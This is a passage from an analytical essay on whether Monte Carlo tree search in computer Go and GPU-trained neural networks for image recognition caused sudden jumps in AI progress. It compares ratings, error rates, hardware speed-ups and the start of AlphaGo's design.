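At first, a position's average result mixes the results of good and bad moves. As the best move receives more of the playouts, the average approaches that move's value. With unlimited playouts and a large enough c, UCT is certain to find the move that a full minimax search would find, though this can take extremely long. Wang and Gelly, in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, stress two practical advantages of UCT over alpha-beta search: the program can stop at any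 moment with a usable answer, and its tree automatically grows deepest where the moves look best.

Most strong programs added rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which gets more information out of each playout. A good move in Go is often good whether a player makes it now or ten turns later. RAVE therefore uses a playout's result to judge every move a player made during it, not only the first, as Gobble had already done. In an example from Gelly and colleagues, the program lost the only playout in which it made a certain move immediately, but won seven of the nine in which that move appeared at some point. RAVE therefore scores the move 7/9 instead of 0/1. The program relies on this rough estimate at first and gives more weight to the direct results as they accumulate. RAVE can mislead when timing matters. Couëtoux and colleagues show a position in which the program Fuego missed the only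 winning move because playing it later would have been a serious mistake.

### Crazy Stone and MoGo

Crazy Stone won a 9×9 tournament on KGS in 2006, ahead of eight other entrants including GNU Go. Coulom called the result spectacular but warned that the tournament had only six rounds and that luck had probably played a large part. Separate 100-game matches against GNU Go supported his caution. Crazy Stone won 25% of games with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 and 36% with 16, while GNU Go used only about 22 seconds. Crazy Stone mostly lost through tactical sequences too deep for its search, and it won by evaluating the whole board better. Coulom doubted that the method would extend to full-sized boards, where "an approach based on a global tree search does not seem reasonable".

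The plain method failed on the full board. In the 2007 slides, Coulom rates Crazy Stone's tree search without patterns at about 10 kyu on the 9×9 board but about 30 kyu on the full board, the level of a complete beginner. Coulom then had the program learn from human games which moves people tend to play in each local situation. These patterns made the playouts more realistic and let the search start with a few likely moves and add the others gradually. With them, Crazy Stone reached 2 kyu on the full board and overtook the classical programs.

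MoGo, written by Yizao Wang and Sylvain Gelly, was the first Go program to use UCT. From August 2006 it led a ranking of 142 programs on a server for 9×9 games. It also depended on patterns, though Wang and Gelly wrote these by hand. Each pattern covered a 3×3 area, and the program looked for matches around the last move, so that playouts contained sensible local replies. At 70,000 playouts per move, the patterns raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 41% to 80%, a gain of about 300 Elo points.

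The "single algorithm" behind the progress in Go was a search method plus a good deal of Go knowledge. Couëtoux and colleagues judge that, on large problems, the knowledge in the playouts and the tree matters much more than the rule for balancing exploration. Once MoGo had RAVE, it played best with c set to zero, which removes the bonus for uncertainty. Classical programs already had the knowledge before 2006 but did not achieve comparable results with it, and MCTS gave programmers a much better way to use it.

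The MCTS program MoGo won the full-board Go tournament at the 2007 Computer Olympiad, and MCTS programs won every later one up to 2013. Large budgets do not explain this success. Grace notes that individuals, pairs of programmers and university teams wrote most Go programs, including Crazy Stone, MoGo and Zen. Some did borrow large machines, and MoGo at one point ran on 800 processor cores of a Dutch supercomputer.

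### Games against professionals

MCTS programs first came close to the best human players on the 9×9 board. According to Gelly and colleagues, MoGo beat the 5-dan professional Guo Juan in a fast game in 2007, though Couëtoux and colleagues date the first win against a professional to 2008. In August 2009 Fuego beat the 9-dan professional Chou Chun-hsun (also written Zhou Junxun). Enzenberger, Müller and colleagues describe this in *Fuego* as the first win by a program over a top professional on that board. Two months later MoGo beat Chou as Black, the less favorable side.

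Single wins on the 9×9 board did not show that programs were better than the top human players. In November 2012 Zen, then one of the two strongest programs, lost six 9×9 games in a row to three professionals. Couëtoux and colleagues considered programs roughly equal to the top players on that board at the end of 2013, but saw no proof that they were better.

On the full board, professionals gave the programs handicaps. These are some of the programs' wins:

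| Date | Professional | Handicap | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 stones | MoGo |
| December 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones | Crazy Stone |
| February 2009 | Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan | 7 stones | MoGo |
| November 2010 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 5 stones | Zen |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones | Zen |
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 stones | Crazy Stone |

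The winning handicap fell from nine stones to four in about three and a half years, or about 1.4 stones a year, and then stayed at four for at least another year. These games come from a list that leaves out the programs' losses, which makes them look stronger than they were. The sources disagree on Zen's handicap against Aoba, which Gelly and colleagues give as six stones instead of five.

Zen's rating of 4 dan on KGS put it in the top 5% of about 30,000 rated players, and a version of Zen held a stable 6 dan there in November 2013. Couëtoux and colleagues put a program of that strength about four stones below a top professional. Since all professionals fall within a range of two or three stones, the best programs were slightly weaker than the weakest professionals. On the full board, MCTS had therefore not reached even the first stage of obsolescence, at which a machine beats typical experts.

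### Was it a jump?

The KGS ratings allow a rough test. Programmers could use whatever hardware they liked, and Grace notes that they tended to bring more impressive machines to the more important competitions. The ratings therefore include some progress that came from hardware and spending. The first row starts from the classical programs, and the dates are approximate:

| Period | Rating of a leading program | Ranks gained | Ranks per year |
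|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2006 to November 2007 | 6 kyu to 2 kyu | 4 | 3 |
| November 2007 to early 2011 | 2 kyu to 4 dan | 5 | 1.6 |
| Early 2011 to November 2013 | 4 dan to 6 dan | 2 | 0.7 |

Grace's records suggest a long-run average of about one stone a year. At that rate, the first four ranks would take four years. They took about 1.3, so the discontinuity is less than three years even if the whole gain came in a single step. Counting all nine ranks up to early 2011 as one step gives 4.5 years. Both are well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

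A slower baseline makes the advance look larger. Brügmann reports that The Many Faces of Go was rated 12 kyu on another server by 1993. If the two servers' ratings are comparable, classical programs gained only six ranks in the next 13 years, or less than half a rank a year. The rise to 2 kyu is then a discontinuity of about seven years, and the whole rise to 4 dan is one of about 15 years. But programs passed through the ranks in between over several years, so the 15-year figure reflects a steeper trend rather than one sudden event.

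Even the change in trend mostly disappears over a longer period. Programs rose from 12 kyu in 1993 to 6 dan in 2013, which is 17 ranks in 20 years, or 0.85 a year, close to Grace's average. A 1993 forecast of one rank a year would have put programs at 6 dan in 2010, three years before Zen held that rating. On this view, MCTS helped programs catch up after a slow period, which does not count as a discontinuity. However, Fotland warned that the early ratings, from before programs played on KGS, are poor estimates because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

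Progress had also been uneven before MCTS. Until 2000, the winner of an annual computer tournament, the Ing Cup, played a challenge match against strong young players, with prizes for winning at smaller and smaller handicaps. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell by a little under one stone a year on average. It fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and did not change during another three years. Some of this unevenness arose because the prize handicaps were two stones apart. Still, a gain of four stones in about a year had a precedent when Crazy Stone and MoGo appeared.

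Progress after the first burst was closer to normal. Grace finds that Zen improved by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013, and a separate list of program ratings from 2007 onwards also shows about one stone a year. MCTS probably restarted progress after a slow decade and, for a year or two, made it about three times as fast as the long-run average. That is an important advance, but too small to count as a ten-year discontinuity, and MCTS alone did not take programs past the best humans on the full board.

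### How much faster hardware helped

MCTS also let Go programs benefit directly from faster computers, which could simply run more playouts. Grace estimates the gain at roughly 100 Elo points per doubling of playouts, similar to the figures for chess. The gain shrinks as the number of playouts grows. Couëtoux and colleagues report how often MoGo beat a copy of itself that had half as many playouts per move. The Elo equivalents follow from the formula for expected scores:

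| Playouts of the weaker copy | Wins on 9×9 | Elo gain | Wins on 19×19 | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

As with Stockfish, these matches between copies of one program probably overstate the gains, and MoGo gained less against a different opponent. In tests by Wang and Gelly, an early version with purely random playouts won 26% of its 9×9 games against GNU Go with 5 seconds per move, 42% with 20 seconds and 52% with 60 seconds. The first increase in time added about 60 Elo points per doubling, and the second about 45.

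At 60 points per doubling, the 300 points from MoGo's patterns equal five doublings, or about 32 times as much computing. Adding processors was less effective than using one faster processor. With four processors, MoGo gained about 100 points, or 50 per doubling. This is because MCTS uses the result of each playout to decide where the next one should start, which it cannot do for playouts that run at the same time.

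### Could MCTS have worked in 1993?

Brügmann had most of the ingredients of MCTS 13 years before Coulom, but he probably lacked the computing power as well as the full idea. His program Gobble took about a minute to run several hundred 9×9 playouts on his PC, which had a 286 processor, and a few seconds on an IBM workstation. If the workstation managed 100 playouts a second, it was about a hundred times slower than the computers that Bouzy and Helmstetter used ten years later.

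At that speed, the 70,000 playouts per move in MoGo's tests would have taken about 12 minutes, and a 9×9 game in which the program made 30 moves would have lasted six hours. That is too slow for a tournament but not for an experiment, so a researcher with a workstation could probably have discovered in 1993 that tree search improves on Gobble's simple averages. On the PC, each move would have taken about four hours.

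On the full board, an MCTS program running on 1993 hardware would have been far weaker than the programs of 2007, even with the same methods. The length of a playout grows with the number of points on the board, so the workstation would have run only about 22 playouts a second, or fewer than 700 in half a minute. MoGo's results suggest that each doubling in that range was worth hundreds of Elo points on the full board, and a computer a hundred times as fast has the advantage of almost seven such doublings.

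By about 2003, however, programmers had enough computing power for a strong 9×9 program but no good way to combine playouts with a tree. Bouzy and Helmstetter could run thousands of playouts a second, and Coulom's experiments three years later used an ordinary PC. This was a hardware overhang, though probably one of a few years rather than 13. These estimates are based only on the speed of playouts. A direct test would limit a later MCTS program to the computing power of a 1993 machine, as Hippke did with Stockfish for chess.

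### Positions that more playouts did not solve

More computation hardly reduced some weaknesses of MCTS programs. In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs in 2012 and 2013 on 9×9 positions they had designed to expose such weaknesses. They gave the MCTS programs between 1,000 and 128,000 playouts per position.

One set contained 15 positions in which White had two separate groups of stones and was winning. Both groups were safe with correct play, but they could easily die in a playout because the random moves defended them badly. White needs both groups to win, so if each survives in 60% of playouts, White wins only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them, and the program's estimate favors Black. Most of the seven programs that could report their estimates failed in more than half of the positions, even though any estimate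 that gave Black a 50% chance or less counted as a pass. When Huang and Müller made one group completely secure, most of the programs did much better, because the search could resolve a single fight.

Fuego had lost a real game in Barcelona in 2010 because of the same weakness. Its human opponent, a 4-dan professional, considered the game over after 12 moves, but Fuego kept estimating its chances at close to 50% for the next 30 moves.

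The second set had 33 positions involving seki, a standoff in which neither side can attack without losing its own stones. Zen and Steenvreter, whose playouts contained a lot of Go knowledge, solved all 33, while Fuego, which had no knowledge of seki in its playouts, failed about half. The classical program GNU Go solved 29. Extra playouts helped only slightly in most cases, though the program Aya improved from 27 correct answers with 1,000 playouts to 32 with 128,000.

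Capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, were difficult for MCTS programs for a related reason. The order in which a player fills the opponent's remaining empty points often does not matter. If there are eight such points, a person sees this at once and counts them, while an MCTS program treats the 40,320 possible orders as different sequences and uses its playouts to compare them. Couëtoux and colleagues found that no MCTS program of the time could reliably distinguish a race that needed an immediate move from one that was already decided.

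Programmers could fix some of these problems by putting more Go knowledge into the playouts, as in Zen. But this slowed the playouts, and stronger moves in the playouts did not always make the program stronger. If playouts become too predictable, they repeat the same mistakes, and averaging no longer removes them. Couëtoux and colleagues concluded that encoding human expertise was still the main bottleneck, as it had been for classical programs.

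Researchers writing in IEEE Spectrum (2014) thought that MCTS had a chance of mastering Go, but progress was slow by then. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and that experts expected grandmaster-level play to take at least another ten years. The experts were wrong because AlphaGo soon combined MCTS with neural networks, which could learn from examples much of what programmers had struggled to write down.

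## Image recognition: neural networks on graphics processors

Go programmers struggled to write down what strong players see on the board, and researchers had the same difficulty with photographs. Nobody can state exact rules for telling a cat from a dog by the brightness of the pixels. A neural network can instead learn the difference from labeled examples. Researchers knew the basic training method by the 1980s, but networks did not beat people in an image-recognition contest until 2011, and they took over the field after 2012. The winning networks ran on GPUs, so in this case new hardware looks like an obvious cause of a sudden jump.

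### How a neural network learns

A network passes the pixel values of an image through a series of layers, each with many units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies a simple nonlinear function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Without f, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The last layer has one unit for each category, and the program converts these units' outputs into probabilities. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the answer is. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct category. The loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9, and about 2.3 if p is 0.1.

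Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. For each weight, the program calculates a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. It then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Backpropagation finds the gradients by working backwards from the loss. For example, a tiny network with two weights and no function f multiplies an input of 1 by 2, multiplies the result by 3, and so outputs 6 when the correct answer is 5. If the loss is the square of the error, it equals 1 and rises at a rate of 2 as the output increases. The second weight has an input of 2, so its gradient is 2 × 2 = 4. The first weight affects the output only through the second, so its gradient is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 1.94 and 2.96, the output falls to 5.74 and the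 loss falls to 0.55. Even in a network with millions of weights, one backward pass gives every gradient and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

Most of the networks in this history are convolutional. Each unit in the early layers takes input from a small patch of the image, and units for different patches share weights. A set of weights that detects an edge in one corner can therefore detect the same kind of edge anywhere in the image. Many of these networks also use max pooling, which shrinks the image from layer to layer by keeping only the strongest response in each small area.

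### Why graphics processors suit this work

Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, put the weights of a layer into a matrix W and the inputs from many examples into the columns of a matrix X. The whole layer is then one formula, where B holds the constants:

outputs = f(W × X + B)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, processing 100 images takes 100 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. The backward pass consists mostly of similar products. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) showed how to "unroll" convolution into a matrix product for both the forward and backward passes. BAIR's *Caffe*, a widely used software package for training networks, uses the same approach.

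An ordinary processor (CPU) can carry out any sequence of complicated instructions quickly, and much of the chip serves that purpose. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), CPUs are poorly suited to matrix multiplication because data must pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. A GPU has faster memory and applies the same simple operation to many pixels at once, so more of the chip can do arithmetic. Processing many images together also helps, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it many times.

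GPUs were also cheap for what they could do, because video games had created a mass market. According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30–80 million to develop. Engineers had designed special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but demand was too low to cover such costs.

### How large were the speed-ups?

Oh and Jung used a neural network to find text in images. Programmers at the time had to express their calculations as graphics operations, so Oh and Jung had the GPU draw a rectangle over the whole screen and compute one weighted sum for each pixel. Moving the work from a CPU to the GPU cut the processing time from 11.7 seconds to 0.53, a factor of 22. Almost 90% of the remaining time went into loading the data onto the GPU as textures. These times are for running a trained network, not training one. Oh and Jung do not name the CPU, and if it was slow or its program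 was inefficient, the speed-up is inflated.

Programming graphics processors became much easier in 2007, when the chip company NVIDIA released CUDA, a language similar to C. In *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabeled data, up to 55 times as fast as on a dual-core CPU. Another version of their abstract gives 70 times. Training a network with 100 million adjustable numbers took around a day instead of several weeks. For sparse coding, another way of learning from unlabeled data, the speedup over previous methods was only 5 to 16 times, and part of it came from a new algorithm.

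In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) reported that a GTX 280 graphics card did the main training calculations 40 times as fast as a Core 2 Quad CPU. They considered earlier speed-ups, including those of Chellapilla and colleagues, "relatively modest". They also noted that special instructions for doing several calculations at once could make a CPU program up to four times as fast. If their CPU program did not use these instructions, adding them could have cut the GPU's advantage to about tenfold.

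A speed-up can be converted into years of ordinary progress. A 70-fold speed-up is about six doublings, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64. If computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, six doublings take 9 to 12 years. The other figures convert as follows:

| Work | Baseline | Speed-up | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, running a network | CPU of unknown type | 22 | 7 to 9 |
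| Raina and colleagues, deep belief networks | Dual-core CPU | 55 to 70 | 9 to 12 |
| Raina and colleagues, sparse coding | Previous methods | 5 to 16 | 3.5 to 8 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, training | Core 2 Quad CPU | 40 | 8 to 11 |
| The same, if the CPU program were four times as fast | Core 2 Quad CPU | 10 | 5 to 7 |

A researcher who switched from a CPU to a GPU could gain up to a decade of computing progress almost at once. But GPUs improved gradually, and the field as a whole spent most of a decade learning to use them.

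### Handwritten digits: an old algorithm with more computing

Cireşan and colleagues tested whether deep networks had failed because the method was wrong or because nobody had trained them for long enough. They used MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Their best network had 12 million weights and no convolutional layers. They trained it by plain backpropagation, slightly distorting the training images so that it rarely received the same one twice. Training took 115 hours on a graphics processor and would have taken about six months on a conventional processor, which was about 40 times slower.

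The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test images, while the best earlier methods, which were more complicated, had misread 39 and 40. A difference of four images could easily be luck, but the result showed that an old, simple algorithm could match newer ones with enough computing power. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) also credits the record mainly to the GPU.

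The jump in computing did not cause a similar jump in accuracy. The best programs of 1998 had error rates of 0.7–0.8% on these digits, according to the blogger srconstantin, and by 2006 the record was 0.39%. Starting from 0.7%, the record error rate fell about 7% a year. At that pace it would have reached 0.29% by 2010, so the GPU network's 0.35% was slightly behind the trend.

In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained 35 convolutional networks separately and averaged their answers. This lowered the record error rate to 0.23%, close to the human rate of about 0.2%. The result was only about a year ahead of the same trend.

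They also estimated how much computing had improved since the early 1990s, when neural networks had disappointed researchers. Ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times as fast, and a GPU added a further factor of 50 to 100 over standard serial code. If these figures can be multiplied, they amount to about 22 doublings, with around six from the GPU. Most of the increase had therefore come from two decades of steady improvement in ordinary chips.

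### Traffic signs: a first win over people

In August 2011 a committee of networks from the same Swiss group beat people in a contest to recognize German traffic signs. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues organized the contest and describe it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). The images came from a camera in a moving car, and each showed a single sign from one of 43 classes. Many were tiny, dark or blurred.

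The organizers measured human accuracy in two ways. In the first, 32 people shared the 12,630 test images, each labeling about 400. In the second, the organizers gave eight people the same 500 practice images and asked the most accurate person to label the whole test set over several sessions. People also saw an enlarged copy and a higher-contrast copy of each image.

| Contestant | Correct | Errors |
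|---|---|---|
| Committee of networks (Cireşan's team) | 99.46% | 0.54% |
| Best person | 99.22% | 0.78% |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | 1.16% |
| Another convolutional network | 98.31% | 1.69% |
| Random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) | 96.14% | 3.86% |
| Simple linear method | 95.68% | 4.32% |

Cireşan and colleagues report that people made twice as many errors as their program. This is true of the average person, but the best person made only about 1.4 times as many. That difference is still larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.014), but the best person clearly beat every other program.

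The committee's lead came mainly from speed limit signs, which accounted for more than 70% of the best person's errors. These errors were especially common in small images where the digits were hard to read. The same person made no mistakes on signs more than 45 pixels across. The committee was worse than the best person at recognizing danger signs and signs with unique shapes, and it repeatedly misread one overexposed right-of-way sign that people would find easy. A driver can wait until a sign gets closer, so the committee's advantage on small images would matter less on the road.

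Training the committee took 37 hours on four GPUs, according to Cireşan and colleagues. We cannot tell how many years of progress this win represents, because earlier researchers had tested their programs on different and mostly private sets of images. Later programs did better, including a network that got 99.71% correct, with about half as many errors as the committee, according to the organizers' leaderboard, the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*.

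SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021) lists four contests that the group's GPU-trained networks won between May 2011 and September 2012, in Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and medical images.

### AlexNet

The result that persuaded most researchers came in the 2012 ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs from the internet, and the contest used 1,000 categories, including more than 120 breeds of dog. Programs learned from 1.2 million images and then labeled 100,000 new ones. They could give five answers for each image, and the organizers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

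Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the network now known as AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with about 60 million weights. They trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580 consumer gaming cards. The network was too large for the memory of one card, so they split it between the two.

AlexNet got 16.4% of the images wrong, and the next best team got 26.2% wrong. By 2014 all the leading entrants relied on convolutional networks. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the history of the contest, and the lowest error rates among entries that used only the official training images were:

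| Year | Lowest error rate | Fall since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |

### Was AlexNet a discontinuity?

According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend in the error rate, four years ahead in its logarithm and six years ahead in its inverse.

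The trend behind these figures rests on only two data points, the winners of 2010 and 2011. If the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 27% instead of 25.8%, progress before AlexNet would look half as fast on the logarithmic measure, and AlexNet would be a discontinuity of more than ten years. With an error rate of 24.5%, the discontinuity would be only two years. Who happened to enter could easily change the winning result by about one percentage point. The organizers also changed some of the categories in both 2011 and 2012, though Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. The data show no ten-year jump, as AI Impacts says, but they are too sparse to rule one out.

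AlexNet reduced the error rate by 36% in 2012, and the next two winners reduced it by 29% and 43%. Compared with those gains, AlexNet's looks normal, and the slow year before it looks like the exception. Srconstantin finds that the logarithm of the error rate fell roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a break in 2012. Either way, AlexNet began a period of much faster progress, which had larger effects than the one-year gain.

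### GPUs, data or training methods?

The GPUs, the size of the ImageNet collection and some training methods were new or recent in AlexNet. The historian Hansen Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, credits the availability of large labeled datasets and the computing power of GPUs. Russakovsky and colleagues mention both, along with an efficient implementation of the algorithm.

Every team in the contest had the same 1.2 million images, so the data cannot explain why AlexNet beat the others by ten points. But its advantage would probably have been much smaller with fewer images, because a network with 60 million weights can memorize a small collection instead of learning general patterns. Training on additional images from outside the official set lowered AlexNet's error rate only slightly, from 16.4% to 15.3%.

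Two of the training methods, rectified units and dropout, became famous. Rectified units use the function f(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Older networks often used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope at every layer, so eight layers of sigmoids can shrink a gradient to 1/65,536 of its size, ignoring the weights. A rectified unit avoids this shrinkage for positive inputs because its slope there is 1. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each training image. This makes it harder for the network to memorize the training images, because no unit can depend on particular others being active.

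These methods helped AlexNet, but the committees that won in 2011 and 2012 did without them. They used an S-shaped function and relied on distorted images, rather than dropout, to prevent memorizing. Their images were much smaller than ImageNet photographs, so AlexNet may still have needed the newer methods.

GPUs made training AlexNet practical. If each of its two GPUs did the work of 40 to 70 CPUs, the same training on one CPU would have taken one to two years. This estimate is rough, since the speed-ups come from older chips and different networks. Researchers need many training runs to learn what works, and few would have waited that long for each.

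A rich organization could have used many CPUs instead. Google trained a nine-layer network for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). A year later, Hooker reports, other researchers solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. GPUs therefore did more to make the experiment affordable to others than to make it possible.

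The computing power was available a little before AlexNet. In 2009, Raina and colleagues trained a network with more parameters than AlexNet on a GPU in about a day, although with a different kind of training. The ImageNet contest began in 2010. This suggests a hardware overhang of perhaps two or three years, during which researchers had the chips and then the data but had not yet combined them.

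### The hardware lottery

Hooker sees a much longer delay. Researchers had combined convolutional networks with backpropagation by 1989, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until more than two decades later. Hooker blames this mostly on the CPU and calls it an example of the "hardware lottery", where a research idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. On this account, it was luck that GPUs suited deep networks, since their designers had games in mind.

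Software added to the delay. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Convenient tools for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

If Hooker is right, an algorithm's sudden success can depend more on the chips that people happen to own than on the algorithm's quality, and other neglected methods might succeed on suitable hardware. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to recognize objects from different angles, which runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about today's chips, which suit the transformer, the standard design for language models, better than alternatives such as text diffusion. Hooker concedes that such claims are difficult to test, because nobody can observe how an idea would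 have fared on different hardware.

Gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that the cost of trial and error caused the delay. Supercomputers could have run impressive demonstrations years earlier if anyone had known the right techniques, but finding them took many failed attempts, which nobody would pay for on a supercomputer. Methods with more built-in human knowledge also have the advantage over neural networks when computers are slow and data is scarce. The field therefore looked unpromising until a single cheap GPU was enough to set records. If people had known the techniques all along, they would have seen gradual progress from the 1980s onwards.

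Both accounts make the advance look less sudden than it did at the time, but they disagree about how much earlier it could have come. Hooker's account implies that better hardware for matrix multiplication in the 1990s could have brought success years earlier. Gwern thinks that the long delay was inherent in the approach and that no realistic change would have shortened it by decades. The digit experiments support part of each view. Plain backpropagation did become competitive when given more computing power, as Hooker would expect. But most of that extra power came from general progress in chips, and no change in chip design could have supplied it in 1990. A better test would limit modern training methods to the computing power of a 1990s supercomputer.

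### "Superhuman" on ImageNet

AlexNet did not beat people, although Hansen Hsu writes that it showed "greater than human reliability". The usual figure for human error on ImageNet is 5.1%, less than a third of AlexNet's error rate. In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, the first below the human figure.

The 5.1% human error rate came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had this annotator practice on 500 images and then label 1,500 test images, choosing up to five of the 1,000 categories for each. The screen listed the categories with 13 example pictures each. Labeling took about a minute per image on average, but several minutes for some animals. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images.

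A second annotator practiced on only 100 images and then labeled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%. Almost half of the errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. Networks reached this annotator's level in 2013, when the winner had an error rate of 11.7%, and the first annotator's level about two years later. With so few people tested, neither date is good evidence of what experts could do.

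The difference between 5.1% and 4.94% also amounts to only two or three images out of 1,500, well within the human figure's margin of error of about one percentage point either way. The result from He et al. is best read as a tie with one well-practiced person.

People and networks had similar error rates but made different mistakes. About 37% of the first annotator's errors involved closely related categories such as dog breeds, and another 24% came from overlooking a category. A dog expert with more practice would probably have scored better. GoogLeNet was better at breeds but had trouble with small or thin objects, photographs with color filters, and drawings or toys. When Russakovsky and colleagues counted an image as correct if either annotator got it right, the human error rate on 204 shared images fell to 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. This measure favors people, who in effect got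 two attempts, but it shows that the two annotators rarely failed on the same images.

### Labels, robustness and people in 2026

Errors in the official labels limit what ImageNet scores can show. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that only about 0.3% of the labels were wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 images of a separate ImageNet test set, and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images show objects from several categories, though each has only one original label. The two estimates cover different images, and the later one also applies revised definitions of the categories. Even so, differences of a fraction of a percentage point between a person's score and a network's now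 look meaningless.

The new labels allow a fairer test of recent models. Volkov and colleagues allowed each model one answer per image and accepted any correct label. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, was right on 91.4% of the images, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 was right on 77.6%. But on images that showed one category and had a wrong original label, EVA-02 was right only 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%. EVA-02 may have learned some of ImageNet's labeling habits along with the categories.

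Toys, drawings and other stylized pictures were still harder to classify, as they had been for GoogLeNet in 2014. Among images with a single category, accuracy on such pictures was 2 points lower for GPT-5.4, 4 points lower for EVA-02 and almost 10 points lower for EfficientNetV2, an older network. Accuracy fell more when the researchers removed the surroundings by cropping images tightly around each object. EVA-02's accuracy dropped by 33 points, and the smallest drop, about 16 points, was for Gemma 4, Google's general-purpose model. Some of this drop comes from small objects that are hard to recognize from a crop.

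Other researchers have built test sets of difficult photographs, sketches and unusual viewpoints to measure such weaknesses, but these have label errors too. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 labels are wrong in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that fool older networks. Low scores partly reflect these bad labels and so overstate how fragile the networks are.

By 2026, more than a decade after the first claims that machines had surpassed people on ImageNet, general-purpose models often matched or beat untrained people at labeling images. Volkov and colleagues found that people working with a model still did better than either alone. An earlier study examined difficult images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. The annotators accepted the model's answer, at least in part, about half of the time, and correctly kept their own in the other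 half.

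## Go: AlphaGo and its successors

Networks that classify photographs can also process a Go board, which is in effect an image of 19 × 19 points, each black, white or empty. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, used such networks to beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fifteen months later a new version won 60 online games in a row against professionals, including the best in the world. AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) but replaced most of the hand-written Go knowledge with networks trained on GPUs.

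### A network that suggests moves

AlphaGo's policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong amateurs, much as AlexNet learned to predict the labels of photographs. According to Zemel, in *COMS 4995 Lecture 16*, the training data contained 29 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS server. A network trained this way could beat GNU Go in 97% of games by playing its most probable move, without looking ahead.

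A network that imitates people learns which moves are common, and these are not always the moves that win. DeepMind therefore had the network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted its weights for each move it had made:

change in weights = learning rate × z × gradient of ln p

Here p is the probability the network gave the move, and z is 1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. Every move in a won game becomes more likely, including the bad ones. But good moves occur more often in won games, so the network improves over many games. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only learned to imitate people.

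### A network that evaluates positions

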